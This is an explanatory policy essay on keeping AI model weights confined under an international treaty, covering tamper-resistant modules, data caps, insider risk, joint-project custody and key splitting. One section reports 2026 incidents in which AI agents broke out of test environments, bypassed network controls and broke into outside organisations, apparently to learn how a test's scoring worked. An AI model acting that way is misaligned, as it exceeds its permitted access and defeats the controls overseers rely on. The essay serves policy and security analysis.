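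RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next important step, and the leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth among their priorities for AI security. But the versions on sale have gaps. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, part of the protection depends on a separate processor. Manufacturers also do not promise that the protection will withstand a physical attack on the chip. A company that rents chips in a guarded data centre may be able to accept this, but it is a serious weakness under a treaty, because a host government that wanted a copy of the weights would have the chips in its own building and plenty of time to work on them.

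Gekker and colleagues describe a stronger device, the secure weight module, which would hold the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant case. The idea comes from the hardware security modules that banks and internet companies use for secret keys. These modules sign messages with a key but have no command for exporting it. A secure weight module would likewise return answers to questions but have no command for exporting the weights.

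Inside the module, the weights would be stored in memory that can be written only once. Inputs and results would use separate memory, and fixed wiring would leave no path from the weights to the output. The chip would run only the few instructions that inference needs, so an attacker could not load another program. A second circuit would continuously check that the chip was running only inference, and the module could erase its contents if somebody tried to open it. Because the chip would have so few functions, engineers might also be able to prove mathematically that important parts of the design are correct, which is infeasible for an ordinary graphics chip.

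No such module exists. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates that tamper resistance good enough to stop a leading state would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they think the complete device is probably several years from production. They aim to keep the loss of speed below 10%. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers. The paper discloses that several of its recommendations could bring the company business, but the module is not among the examples it lists.

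Even with a finished module, an attacker could still copy the model in two ways. The first is to steal the weights during training, which needs far more flexibility than inference and so would probably have to happen outside the module. RAND proposes training on a completely isolated network and loading the weights into modules there. Modules would be the only storage devices allowed to leave with the weights. The second is distillation, which uses a module's answers to train another model. Gekker and colleagues say that limiting what an attacker can learn from these answers is an unsolved problem for many uses.

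### Capping the data that leaves the building

A cap on outgoing data takes advantage of the fact that the weights are much bigger than the text they produce. Over an ordinary data-centre connection, Mistral Large 4 would take 14 minutes to transfer. Suppose instead that the only line out of the building carries 1 million bits per second (1 Mbit/s) and that the hardware cannot go any faster. The transfer time is

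time = size of the weights in bits ÷ speed of the line in bits per second

At 1 million bits per second, sending the model's 1.05 terabytes (8.4 trillion bits) takes about 97 days. A token of English text takes up about 4 bytes (32 bits), so the same line can carry roughly 31,000 tokens a second.

RAND proposes two caps of its own. At SL4, the data leaving in a year should be no more than a small share of the weights' size, such as 5%. At SL5, no more than 50 gigabytes should leave the isolated network in a month. The table shows what each cap would mean for Mistral Large 4.

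| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 1.05 TB | Text it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s, an ordinary connection | 14 minutes | 310 million tokens a second |
| 1 Mbit/s | 97 days | 31,000 tokens a second |
| 50 GB a month | 21 months | 4,800 tokens a second |
| 5% of the weights a year | 20 years | 400 tokens a second |

For a model of this size, the monthly limit from the higher level is much looser than the yearly one from the lower level. The two match only for a model of about 12 terabytes. RAND says the 5% threshold needs more research, and given this mismatch, a treaty should probably tie the cap to the size of each model. The cap also becomes less effective as developers fit more ability into fewer weights. GLM-5.3-Flash scores higher than Mistral Large 4 on the Intelligence Index, but its 0.32 terabytes of weights could be sent over a 1 Mbit/s line in 30 days. Compression shortens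 all of these times, so a cap needs a wide safety margin.

The great advantage of a hardware cap is that it works even when nobody notices the theft. It also gives monitors more time. If monitors have an independent chance *q* of spotting a leak on each day that it continues, the chance that the thief finishes a transfer of *d* days unnoticed is

(1 − *q*)^*d*

If the daily chance of detection, *q*, were 5% (an illustrative figure), a five-day transfer would succeed 77% of the time and a 97-day transfer less than 1% of the time. A slower transfer would have a lower *q* because it is harder to notice, but the extra days would usually still make detection more likely overall, unless the thief could hide the data very well.

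Capping the speed of a site's connection to the outside could also keep the site from being used in a secret training run spread across several locations. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections to one another and an outside connection just fast enough to send text answers.

### How a popular service strains the cap

A cap on outgoing data protects the weights only if the useful output is small compared with them, and the output grows with the number of users while the weights stay the same size. If each user receives 5,000 tokens a day, a 1 Mbit/s line can serve about 540,000 people, provided their requests are spread evenly over the day. Ten million such users would receive 200 gigabytes a day. A line fast enough to serve them could carry out the weights of Mistral Large 4 in a little over five days. Pictures or video would require far more data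 than text.

RAND reports that its experts debated such caps heatedly. Some called them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Based on the arithmetic, each side seems to be right about a different kind of use. A laboratory with a few hundred researchers would hardly notice a 1 Mbit/s limit, but a chatbot for the general public could not operate under one.

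Operators can fit somewhat more useful output within the limit on outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before sending them out, or sending only a summary of many results. Users who want to see the reasoning, perhaps to check it, would no longer be able to.

The SL5 draft makes a bigger sacrifice. It keeps the weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, within a larger network that has no connection to the internet. No cable connects the enclaves, so anything over the data limit has to travel on encrypted disks under guard. This may rule out training one model across several sites, which developers now want to do because a single site can run short of electricity. The draft is mainly intended for a company that could do without a public service because its AI has nearly taken over its own research and earns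 the company more through internal use than it would from customers.

This would be harder to accept in a joint project of the kind Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed, because its system is supposed to be a global public good. A 1 Mbit/s line carries about 2.7 billion tokens a day, or 14 million tokens (about 10 million words) for each of the 193 members of the United Nations. That is plenty for a national research institute, but shared among the public in a country of 50 million, it would give each person one word every five days.

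### People who already have access

Insiders are harder to stop than hackers because some people need access to do their work. RAND's benchmark for SL3 allows up to 100 people to use the weights through interfaces that limit what comes out, up to 50 to work with direct access on an isolated network, and up to 20 to make copies. Some experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, but others thought this was unnecessary and impractical.

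By the earlier formula for leaks, if each of 20 people has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of leaking the weights in any year, the risk over ten years is only about 2%. The SL5 draft also requires two people to approve every critical operation. Twenty people form 190 possible pairs, and if each person decided independently whether to cheat, the chance that both members of some pair would cheat in the same year would be only about 1 in 50,000 over the decade. Assuming independence understates the risk, because a foreign intelligence service that had recruited or threatened one engineer would look for a second.

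Colleagues may notice warning signs in an employee who steals information. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking protected information, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest. Companies can also vet their staff, but they lack a government's powers to investigate them. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. Government vetting would create a problem for a treaty, because other governments might suspect the cleared staff of being agents of the government that vetted them.

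Confinement protects engineers' know-how much less than it protects weights. According to another RAND report, on protecting the techniques behind AI progress, developers can gather weights in one place, but know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people.

### A proof that containment is impossible

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argue that confinement has mathematical limits. Their proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

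No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether running it would harm people, so a containment procedure that relies on such a checker is also impossible. If the checker existed, it could be used to find out whether any given harmless program stops. Someone could write a new program that runs the harmless one and, once that finishes, does something harmful. The new program would cause harm only if the original stops, so checking the new program for harm would show whether the original stops. This would work for every program, which Turing proved impossible.

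The proof is sound, but it shows less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but engineers can still prove things about a particular system, especially one they have kept simple. It is also possible to build a checker that may reject some harmless programs, and security staff already work this way when they block whatever they cannot identify. Turing's result also assumes a computer with unlimited memory, which no real machine has, although checking every state of a large real machine would take impossibly long.

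The proof concerns predicting what a program will do, and a limit on copying can work without such predictions. A line that carries 1 Mbit/s limits how much data any program can send, however clever the program is. The result is more of a problem for anyone who hopes to certify in advance that a confined system's answers will never do harm.

### The escapes of 2026

Events in 2026 have damaged confidence in confinement more than any proof has. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part, and concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

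At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. The same month, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past its network controls and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

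None of the published accounts appears to describe a model's weights leaving its developer's computers. An agent's model normally keeps running on the developer's chips and sends commands to other machines, much as a person can break into a computer abroad without leaving home. These incidents were failures to confine a system's actions, and they did not create the kind of copy that treaty inspectors would have to find.

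A data cap would have made little difference, because the commands needed to attack a computer are tiny compared with a model's weights. A treaty meant to address what a confined model might do, as well as who might copy it, would need separate controls on the model's connections. The SL5 draft treats the two risks separately, and has AI models run their experiments in confined areas outside the weight enclaves. A model that broke out of such an area would still have to get into an enclave to reach any weights.

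The incidents still count against confinement. Anthropic's case involved ordinary mistakes in setting up a test, at a company with skilled staff and strong reasons to be careful. A weight enclave would have stricter rules, but people would also set it up and maintain it, and a treaty might need it to work for decades. The incidents also showed that the models can break into well-run organisations, one of the abilities they would need to self-replicate. RAND designed its 2024 levels for human attackers, but an enclave built now would also need to withstand the model inside it.

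### When the host wants a copy

These security measures work best when the building's owner wants the weights to stay there. RAND's analysis mostly concerns foreign governments trying to steal weights secretly. RAND warns that securing weights will be much harder for organisations in countries whose own intelligence services use state power at home. Under a treaty, the host government may be the party most likely to cheat, and it would control the guards and the vetting. Foreign inspectors could watch the doors and measure the traffic, but the host would know the building far better.

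Tamper-resistant hardware is the most promising answer, because it doesn't depend on the owner's good will. Gekker and colleagues suggest that secure weight modules could support verification among several countries, since each could check that a model was running only inside genuine modules. But China would hardly trust a module designed and manufactured by an American company, which might have built in a backdoor, and the United States would have the same doubt about a Chinese one.

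Whoever holds the keys that certify a module as genuine could certify a fake one and have the weights loaded into it. Gekker and colleagues say that designers must decide early who creates, holds and replaces these keys. If one state holds them all, the others have to trust that state, so a treaty would probably have to divide the keys among the parties.

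## Building and holding an AI system jointly under a treaty

Dividing the keys among several states gives each of them a veto, but a veto gives a state little reason not to steal the system or build its own. Joint development is meant to give states that reason. They would pay for one AI system together, govern it together and share what it produces. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy asked in 2018 how to combine such a project with confinement. Later authors have worked out in some detail how states would vote and share the benefits, but have written much less about who would hold the weights.

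### Why sharing might reduce copying

A member tempted to make a private copy has to weigh what the copy would add against what it might lose. Let *B* be the value of its share in the joint project, *A* the extra advantage of a private copy, and *p* the chance that nobody finds out. Suppose the others expel a cheat they catch, which then has nothing. Staying honest pays if

*B* ≥ *p* × (*B* + *A*)

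which is the same as

*B* ÷ *A* ≥ *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The share has to be worth as much as the extra advantage from cheating if the copy has an even chance of staying hidden, and nine times as much if the chance is nine in ten. Stored copies are hard to find, so *p* is probably high and a generous share alone may not be enough to deter cheating. The formula also overstates how well the project deters cheating, because an expelled cheat would probably still have its copy.

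The project can make *A* smaller, though, because a state that already uses the system for medicine and industry gains less from a private copy than a state with no access. The copy would still let the state do things the other members forbid and insure it against losing access. A firm guarantee of access could therefore matter as much as a larger share of the profits.

The same reasoning applies to states outside the project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes giving non-members cheap but restricted use of the system and a share of the equity, partly to reduce their incentive to steal the weights. Non-members would have to refrain from training frontier models and from attacking members. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio likewise suggested, in comments to an American advisory committee, that poorer countries would find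 a treaty more attractive if they received some of the benefits of AI. Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), lists technology-sharing agreements among the ways to persuade a rival not to attack an AI project.

### What racing does to safety

Joint development is also supposed to end the race between separate projects. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

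capability − *s*

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team picks the safety level that suits it best, given what the others pick. If there are *n* teams and nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster is

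1 − *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or zero if *μ* is at least *e* × *n*. Fewer teams and less enmity both reduce the danger, and a joint project aims at both. The table uses the model's formulas to compare this case with two others, in which teams know their own capability or everybody's.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Range of capability *μ* | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
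| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More knowledge generally makes the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak can catch up only by dropping precautions, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to drop some too. In the last row, where enmity is lower, two teams that know everything about each other are safer than two that know only about themselves, though teams that know nothing are safer still.

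This is a problem for a treaty, because inspections can reveal to each side how far the other has got. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy reply that the problem arises only if nations seek dominance, and that a transparent project for everyone's benefit would not involve seeking it. In the model's terms, they assume that enmity (*e*) is close to zero, but lowering enmity is part of the project's task. Inspectors can also report whether a state has kept the rules without reporting how good its systems are, which may help more.

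Sarah Kreps argues for more openness. She thinks the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities and may miscalculate their way into conflict, so a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Armstrong and colleagues worry instead about accidents caused by haste. Both concerns could be right, in which case inspectors would have to reassure each side about the other's intentions without revealing to either that it was about to lose the race.

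The model is very simple. Teams choose once, can't make binding agreements and can't steal from each other. Theft would make the results worse. When everyone knows everything, the leader's safety level is

lead over the second team ÷ *e*

up to a maximum of 1. If the second team could copy the leader's work, the lead would shrink to zero and the leader's precautions would disappear with it. Securing the weights might therefore make even rival projects safer, since a leader could afford to slow down.

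### Designs from 1946 to 2026

The oldest precedent is the Baruch Plan, which the American financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. It proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. The idea came from a State Department committee, which doubted that inspectors could reliably police national plants. If the authority alone could lawfully run such plants, any national plant would be proof of a violation. A joint AI project with a monopoly would have the same advantage, because a large training run found elsewhere would be a violation whatever its purpose.

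The committee also wanted to spread the plants over many countries, so that no state could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own territory. This works for plutonium, since each plant holds only part of the stock. Spreading an AI model over several data centres has the opposite effect if each centre runs a full copy, because any host state could then get the whole system by seizing the centre on its territory.

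The plan failed. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, while the Americans wanted working controls first, and Baruch insisted that no state be able to veto punishment. The Soviet Union also had its own bomb programme by then, with help from spies inside the American one.

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy chose a more successful model, the International Space Station. Its partners own separate parts that depend on one another, so a partner that left could not take a working station with it, whereas a partner leaving an AI project might be able to take the whole system on a disk. The space station partnership also left out China, which built its own station. American law has barred NASA from most cooperation with China since 2011. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy set no rule for who would hold the weights. They also describe the project as public and open, which is hard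 to reconcile with their call for boxing, because open research would help outsiders rebuild the system.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that puts secrecy first. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and it would work at a single site cut off from the internet, perhaps in a country such as Singapore that has good relations with both the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above about 10^24 FLOP everywhere else and make cloud companies enforce the ban. Members would share the economic benefits and scientific results, but most would have no access to the research at the site. A later version of the plan, *Taking control* (2023), adds regular tests for security weaknesses.

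Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, warned that superhuman AI could emerge within a few years. He proposed a network of laboratories instead of a single one. Non-profit organisations outside government would run the laboratories, which would work together on defences against AI systems that escape human control. In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, he argues that the world should avoid both a single point of failure and too much concentration of power. A network helps with both, but if each laboratory held the same weights, thieves could steal them from any of several sites.

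Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, draws on a commercial model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States and its allies set up Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Member states invested in it, received returns and voted according to how much they used the system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but the most important decisions needed a further 12.5% from other members. Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, two years before the Soviet Union set up a rival that stayed small.

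Intelsat's members also had free access to all its inventions and technical data. This was tolerable for satellites because a state with the designs still needed a rocket to launch one. The same access to an AI project could give every member a copy of the model's weights. Forethought suggests limiting full access to a few founders and leaves for future work how to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

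Forethought's 2026 note deals with custody more directly than the earlier proposals do. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Companies would develop the system under contract, in data centres spread over the founders' territory, with half the computing power in the United States. Leaders of all nine countries would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and distribute the parts among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The note describes itself as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

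### Three rules for custody

Each of these designs needs a rule about where the weights are kept. Every party could hold a copy, or a single site could hold the only copy. The parties could also leave the weights with an operator, such as a company or one member state, and send requests to the system.

| Rule | Where a leak could start | What the host gains by seizing the site | What a departing member keeps |
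|---|---|---|---|
| Every party holds a copy | With any party | Almost nothing, since it already has one | A working model |
| One site holds the only copy | At that site | Possibly the only working model | Know-how |
| Parties have access but no weights | With the operator, or through distillation | Possibly the whole model | Know-how and the outputs it has collected |

Giving every party a copy of the system is the fairest arrangement, but it is also the worst for preventing further copying. If each holder has an illustrative 2% risk of a leak per year, the earlier leak formula puts the chance of at least one leak over ten years at 18% with one holder and 84% with nine. Each party could also alter its copy or run it in secret, and a party that left the treaty would keep the whole system. However, nobody could coerce the other parties by threatening to cut off their access.

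Keeping the system at a single site minimizes the risk of leaks but makes the host most dangerous to the other members. A single site suits an arrangement in which members have access to the system but not its weights, because they can use it without becoming new holders. That access has to be dependable, since a government whose hospitals and tax offices relied on a model that others could switch off would have a strong reason to want its own copy. Members would therefore probably need guaranteed quotas that only a large majority could suspend.

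### How to split a key

The surest way to prevent a single party from opening a stored model is to encrypt it and split the key. The Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose three parties want any two of them to be able to recover a secret, which here is the number 7. They take a straight line that starts at 7, such as

7 + 3*x*

and give each party the height of the line at a different point.

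| Party | *x* | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 13 |
| C | 3 | 16 |

Any two points determine a line. A and B find that the line rises by 3 from one point to the next, so its value at *x* = 0 is 10 − 3 = 7. A and C find a rise of 6 over two steps, which is also 3 per step and gives the same 7. B and C get 13 − (2 × 3) = 7.

A alone knows only that the line passes through 10 at *x* = 1. That is also true of a line that starts at 2 and rises by 8, or one that starts at 9 and rises by 1. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so a single share gives no hint of where the line starts. To require more than two parties, they use a curve instead of a line. Three points determine a parabola, and a six-of-nine rule needs a curve that takes six points to determine.

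The key is commonly 256 bits long, and each share is about the same length, while the encrypted weights of Mistral Large 4 would take up a terabyte. The parties can store backups of the encrypted weights in several countries, because a thief who takes a copy without the key has only random-looking data.

Whoever draws the line knows the secret, so no party should draw it alone. Shares can be added, however. If the parties share a second secret, 5, with the line 5 + 2*x*, their shares are 7, 9 and 11. When each party adds its two shares, the results are 17, 22 and 27. These lie on the line 12 + 5*x*, so the parties can recover 12, the sum of the two secrets, from them. Each party can therefore draw its own line and hand out the shares, and the parties can use the sum of their secrets as the key without anyone having seen it.

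Splitting the key protects a stored copy of the model but not a running one, because the chips need readable weights. Once enough parties have agreed to load the model, anyone who controls the chips can try to copy it. In principle the parties could run the model with the weights still split into shares. Addition is easy this way, but each multiplication requires the parties to exchange messages. Mistral Large 4 needs roughly 50 billion multiplications for every token, so this would be far too slow with present methods. The data centres in Forethought's plan would have the same weakness, since any that ran the model would hold readable weights.

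The number of shares required to unlock the weights is a political choice. In a two-of-three arrangement between the United States, one of its allies and China, the two allies could unlock the weights without China. Rivals would more likely insist that every bloc agree. But then any one bloc could block the use of the system forever, and losing a single share would make the backups inaccessible. Each bloc could reduce the risk of loss by splitting its own share among several offices.

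### Combining confinement with joint development

The parties to a treaty could assemble the combination that Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy asked for from parts of these proposals and the security measures for weights. Suppose the parties form three blocs, one led by the United States, one by China, and one by a group of other countries.

The blocs would start with the site, because confinement has to begin before training. A small neutral country would host a single building with no outside network connection except a slow line for the model's answers. The blocs would build it together, and each would check the chips and wiring before anyone switched them on. Encrypted backups of the model would be stored elsewhere, but no other site would be able to run it.

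The staff would come from all three blocs. Hausenloy and colleagues want strict background checks, monitoring of employees' private lives, and separate teams that each know only part of the work. Employees who disclosed secrets could go to prison. Unlike a national project, a joint one can also require two people from different blocs for every sensitive operation. An intelligence service that has recruited one of its own citizens then still has to recruit a foreigner whose government is watching for such attempts.

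Inspectors from each bloc would live near the site and have the right to enter at any time. They would count chips, measure traffic on the outgoing line and check what staff took off the site, all without needing to see the weights. A separate group would look for large training runs in the rest of the world, since undetected runs could end the project's monopoly.

Members would send in questions and get answers, within quotas. Sharing scientific results would be easier than giving members open-ended use of the model. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be discoveries like those of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and such results are very easy to pass on. A drug design also reveals much less about the model than millions of conversations would. The site would still have to vet what it released. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that a technique for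 getting the same ability from a smaller system could make the largest existing systems much more powerful, so they propose checking research before sharing it, even with members.

The blocs would set up the keys so that all three had to agree before anyone could load the weights onto new hardware or make another backup. Running the model would also require fresh approval from each bloc every day, and the hardware would stop if any bloc's approval did not arrive. Any one bloc could therefore stop the model. The drawback is that a quarrel or a broken cable could shut down a service that many countries relied on.

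A member that wanted to leave would give notice, lose its access and hand back its share of the key. The others would then replace the shares. If they kept the secret 7 but moved to the line 7 + 5*x*, the new shares would be 12, 17 and 22. Someone who combined A's old share of 10 with B's new share of 17 would calculate the wrong secret, 3. But two members that had secretly kept their old shares could still recover 7, and nobody can prove that a share has been deleted, just as nobody can prove that a model has been. The remaining members would therefore have to choose a new key and encrypt the weights again, and any backup encrypted with the old key would remain a risk.

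### If the host seizes the site

If the host's soldiers occupy the building, they cannot use the backups stored there without the other blocs' shares. The running copy is more vulnerable, because on ordinary chips the host's engineers may be able to extract the weights from memory if they can keep the machines powered. Cutting the power clears that memory quickly, so a remote switch might prevent this, but the host could cut the line to the switch first. The model would eventually stop without its daily approvals, but an engineer who already had the machines open might need less than a day to extract the weights.

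A secure weight module would be a much better defence. Until one exists, a joint project of this kind would depend largely on the host's good behaviour and on what the other members could do to the host if it broke the agreement.

The choice of host therefore matters. A small country has fewer chips to run a stolen model on and more to fear from the other members, but it would also find the site harder to defend. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would host half the chips, and the note presents the switches and the split weights as guards against an American takeover. If these safeguards failed, the United States would have the model, the chips to run it on a very large scale, and many of the people who built it.

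### If a member leaves with trained staff

If the custody rule has worked, a member that withdraws peacefully takes no weights with it, but its citizens on the project leave too, and they may know how the system was designed, which experiments failed and how the data was prepared. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that staff sign agreements not to work on similar projects after they leave. A government that had just quit the treaty would be unlikely to enforce these agreements and might order its scientists to break them.

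Britain was once in a similar position. British scientists worked on the American atomic bomb during the war, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most of the cooperation. Britain built its own bomb with the help of people who had been at Los Alamos, and tested it in 1952. Their knowledge surely saved time, but Britain still had to obtain plutonium, and the work took several years. Urenco is a less comforting case, because it was a joint British, Dutch and German company and Khan took its centrifuge designs home to Pakistan.

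Researchers who returned home from a joint AI project would need chips to build their own system, just as British scientists returning from the Manhattan Project needed plutonium to build a bomb. If the treaty controlled chips well, other states might have years to respond, but a country with a large stock of uninspected chips could start training within weeks. Dividing the work between separate teams would help a little, since a member state that left might have experts on only half the system. It would also slow the project and make mistakes harder to notice.

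### Objections to a joint project

A single site would attract spies from around the world. Hausenloy and colleagues respond that determined organisations can keep secrets, and cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. The project is a poor example because, although it hid its purpose from the public, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team, and others passed details to Moscow. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design.

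A better reply is to compare the risk at a single site with the combined risk across several holders. If each of five separate holders has a 2% chance of a leak every year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 9.6%. A single site is safer as long as its own annual risk stays below that, so it could be safer even if it attracted several times as much attention. It could also spend five times as much on protection as each of them.

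Hiring international staff gives more governments, and so more intelligence services, access to the facility. Forethought lists this as a disadvantage compared with a purely American project. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suspected that a multilateral project could hardly prevent the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make it undesirable. Hausenloy and colleagues propose that many countries join the ban on outside development but only a few take part in the most advanced research. This would reduce the number of insiders, though the countries left out might question the value of their membership.

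Members might also run secret projects while enjoying the benefits of the joint one. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy thought it easier to bring states together to build something than to set up a body that forbids things. But a joint project that is supposed to be the only one also needs a ban on others. The consortium's proposed limit is 10^24 FLOP, while Forethought would require permission only above 10^27. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at about 10^25, would be illegal under the consortium's rule but about a hundred times too small to need permission under Forethought's. A lower limit leaves fewer rival systems but requires far more policing.

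Whoever controlled the world's only advanced AI would have enormous power. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) lists this concentration of power as one of three kinds of catastrophic risk, along with chaos caused by weak actors and loss of control over AI. The remedies partly conflict, because spreading copies of the system would prevent a monopoly but also put it within reach of more people who might misuse it.

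Joint control is meant to divide power over an AI system without dividing its weights, and how well it does so depends on the rules for voting and for decrypting the weights. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Votes would be proportional to equity, and ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the approval of six of the nine founders. Together the founders would have 67% of the votes, just enough to meet the first requirement without other members. Companies could buy equity but would get no votes. If they bought all of the 23% on offer to later members, the American share of the votes would rise to 68%, and the need for six founders' approval would be the only check on American control of major decisions.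 Access to the split weights would not depend on equity, since any six founders could decrypt them, with or without the United States.

Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the hardest question, which is whether governments would agree to any of this. Forethought argues that the United States would gain money, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips from agreeing. It notes that Intelsat went from an American law to a signed agreement in two years because the United States negotiated with a small group of allies and left the most contentious points for later. But the United States wanted Intelsat, partly for a victory in the space race, and its government had developed much of the technology. With AI, however, private companies lead, and the current president opposes globalist regulation.

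Vaynman and Volpe, who also contributed to the paper by Kreps and colleagues, propose a cartel of leading states and companies instead of traditional arms control. The cartel would enforce common standards for telling military systems from civilian ones. It may be easier to negotiate, but it would not put anyone's weights under joint custody.

Forethought argues tentatively for an international project. It thinks the details are worth preparing mainly because some event might suddenly change what governments are willing to do. It would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because it assumes the United States would not accept China as one. If China joined, it would have to give up its own frontier training for a minority stake in a system whose weights nine other countries held.
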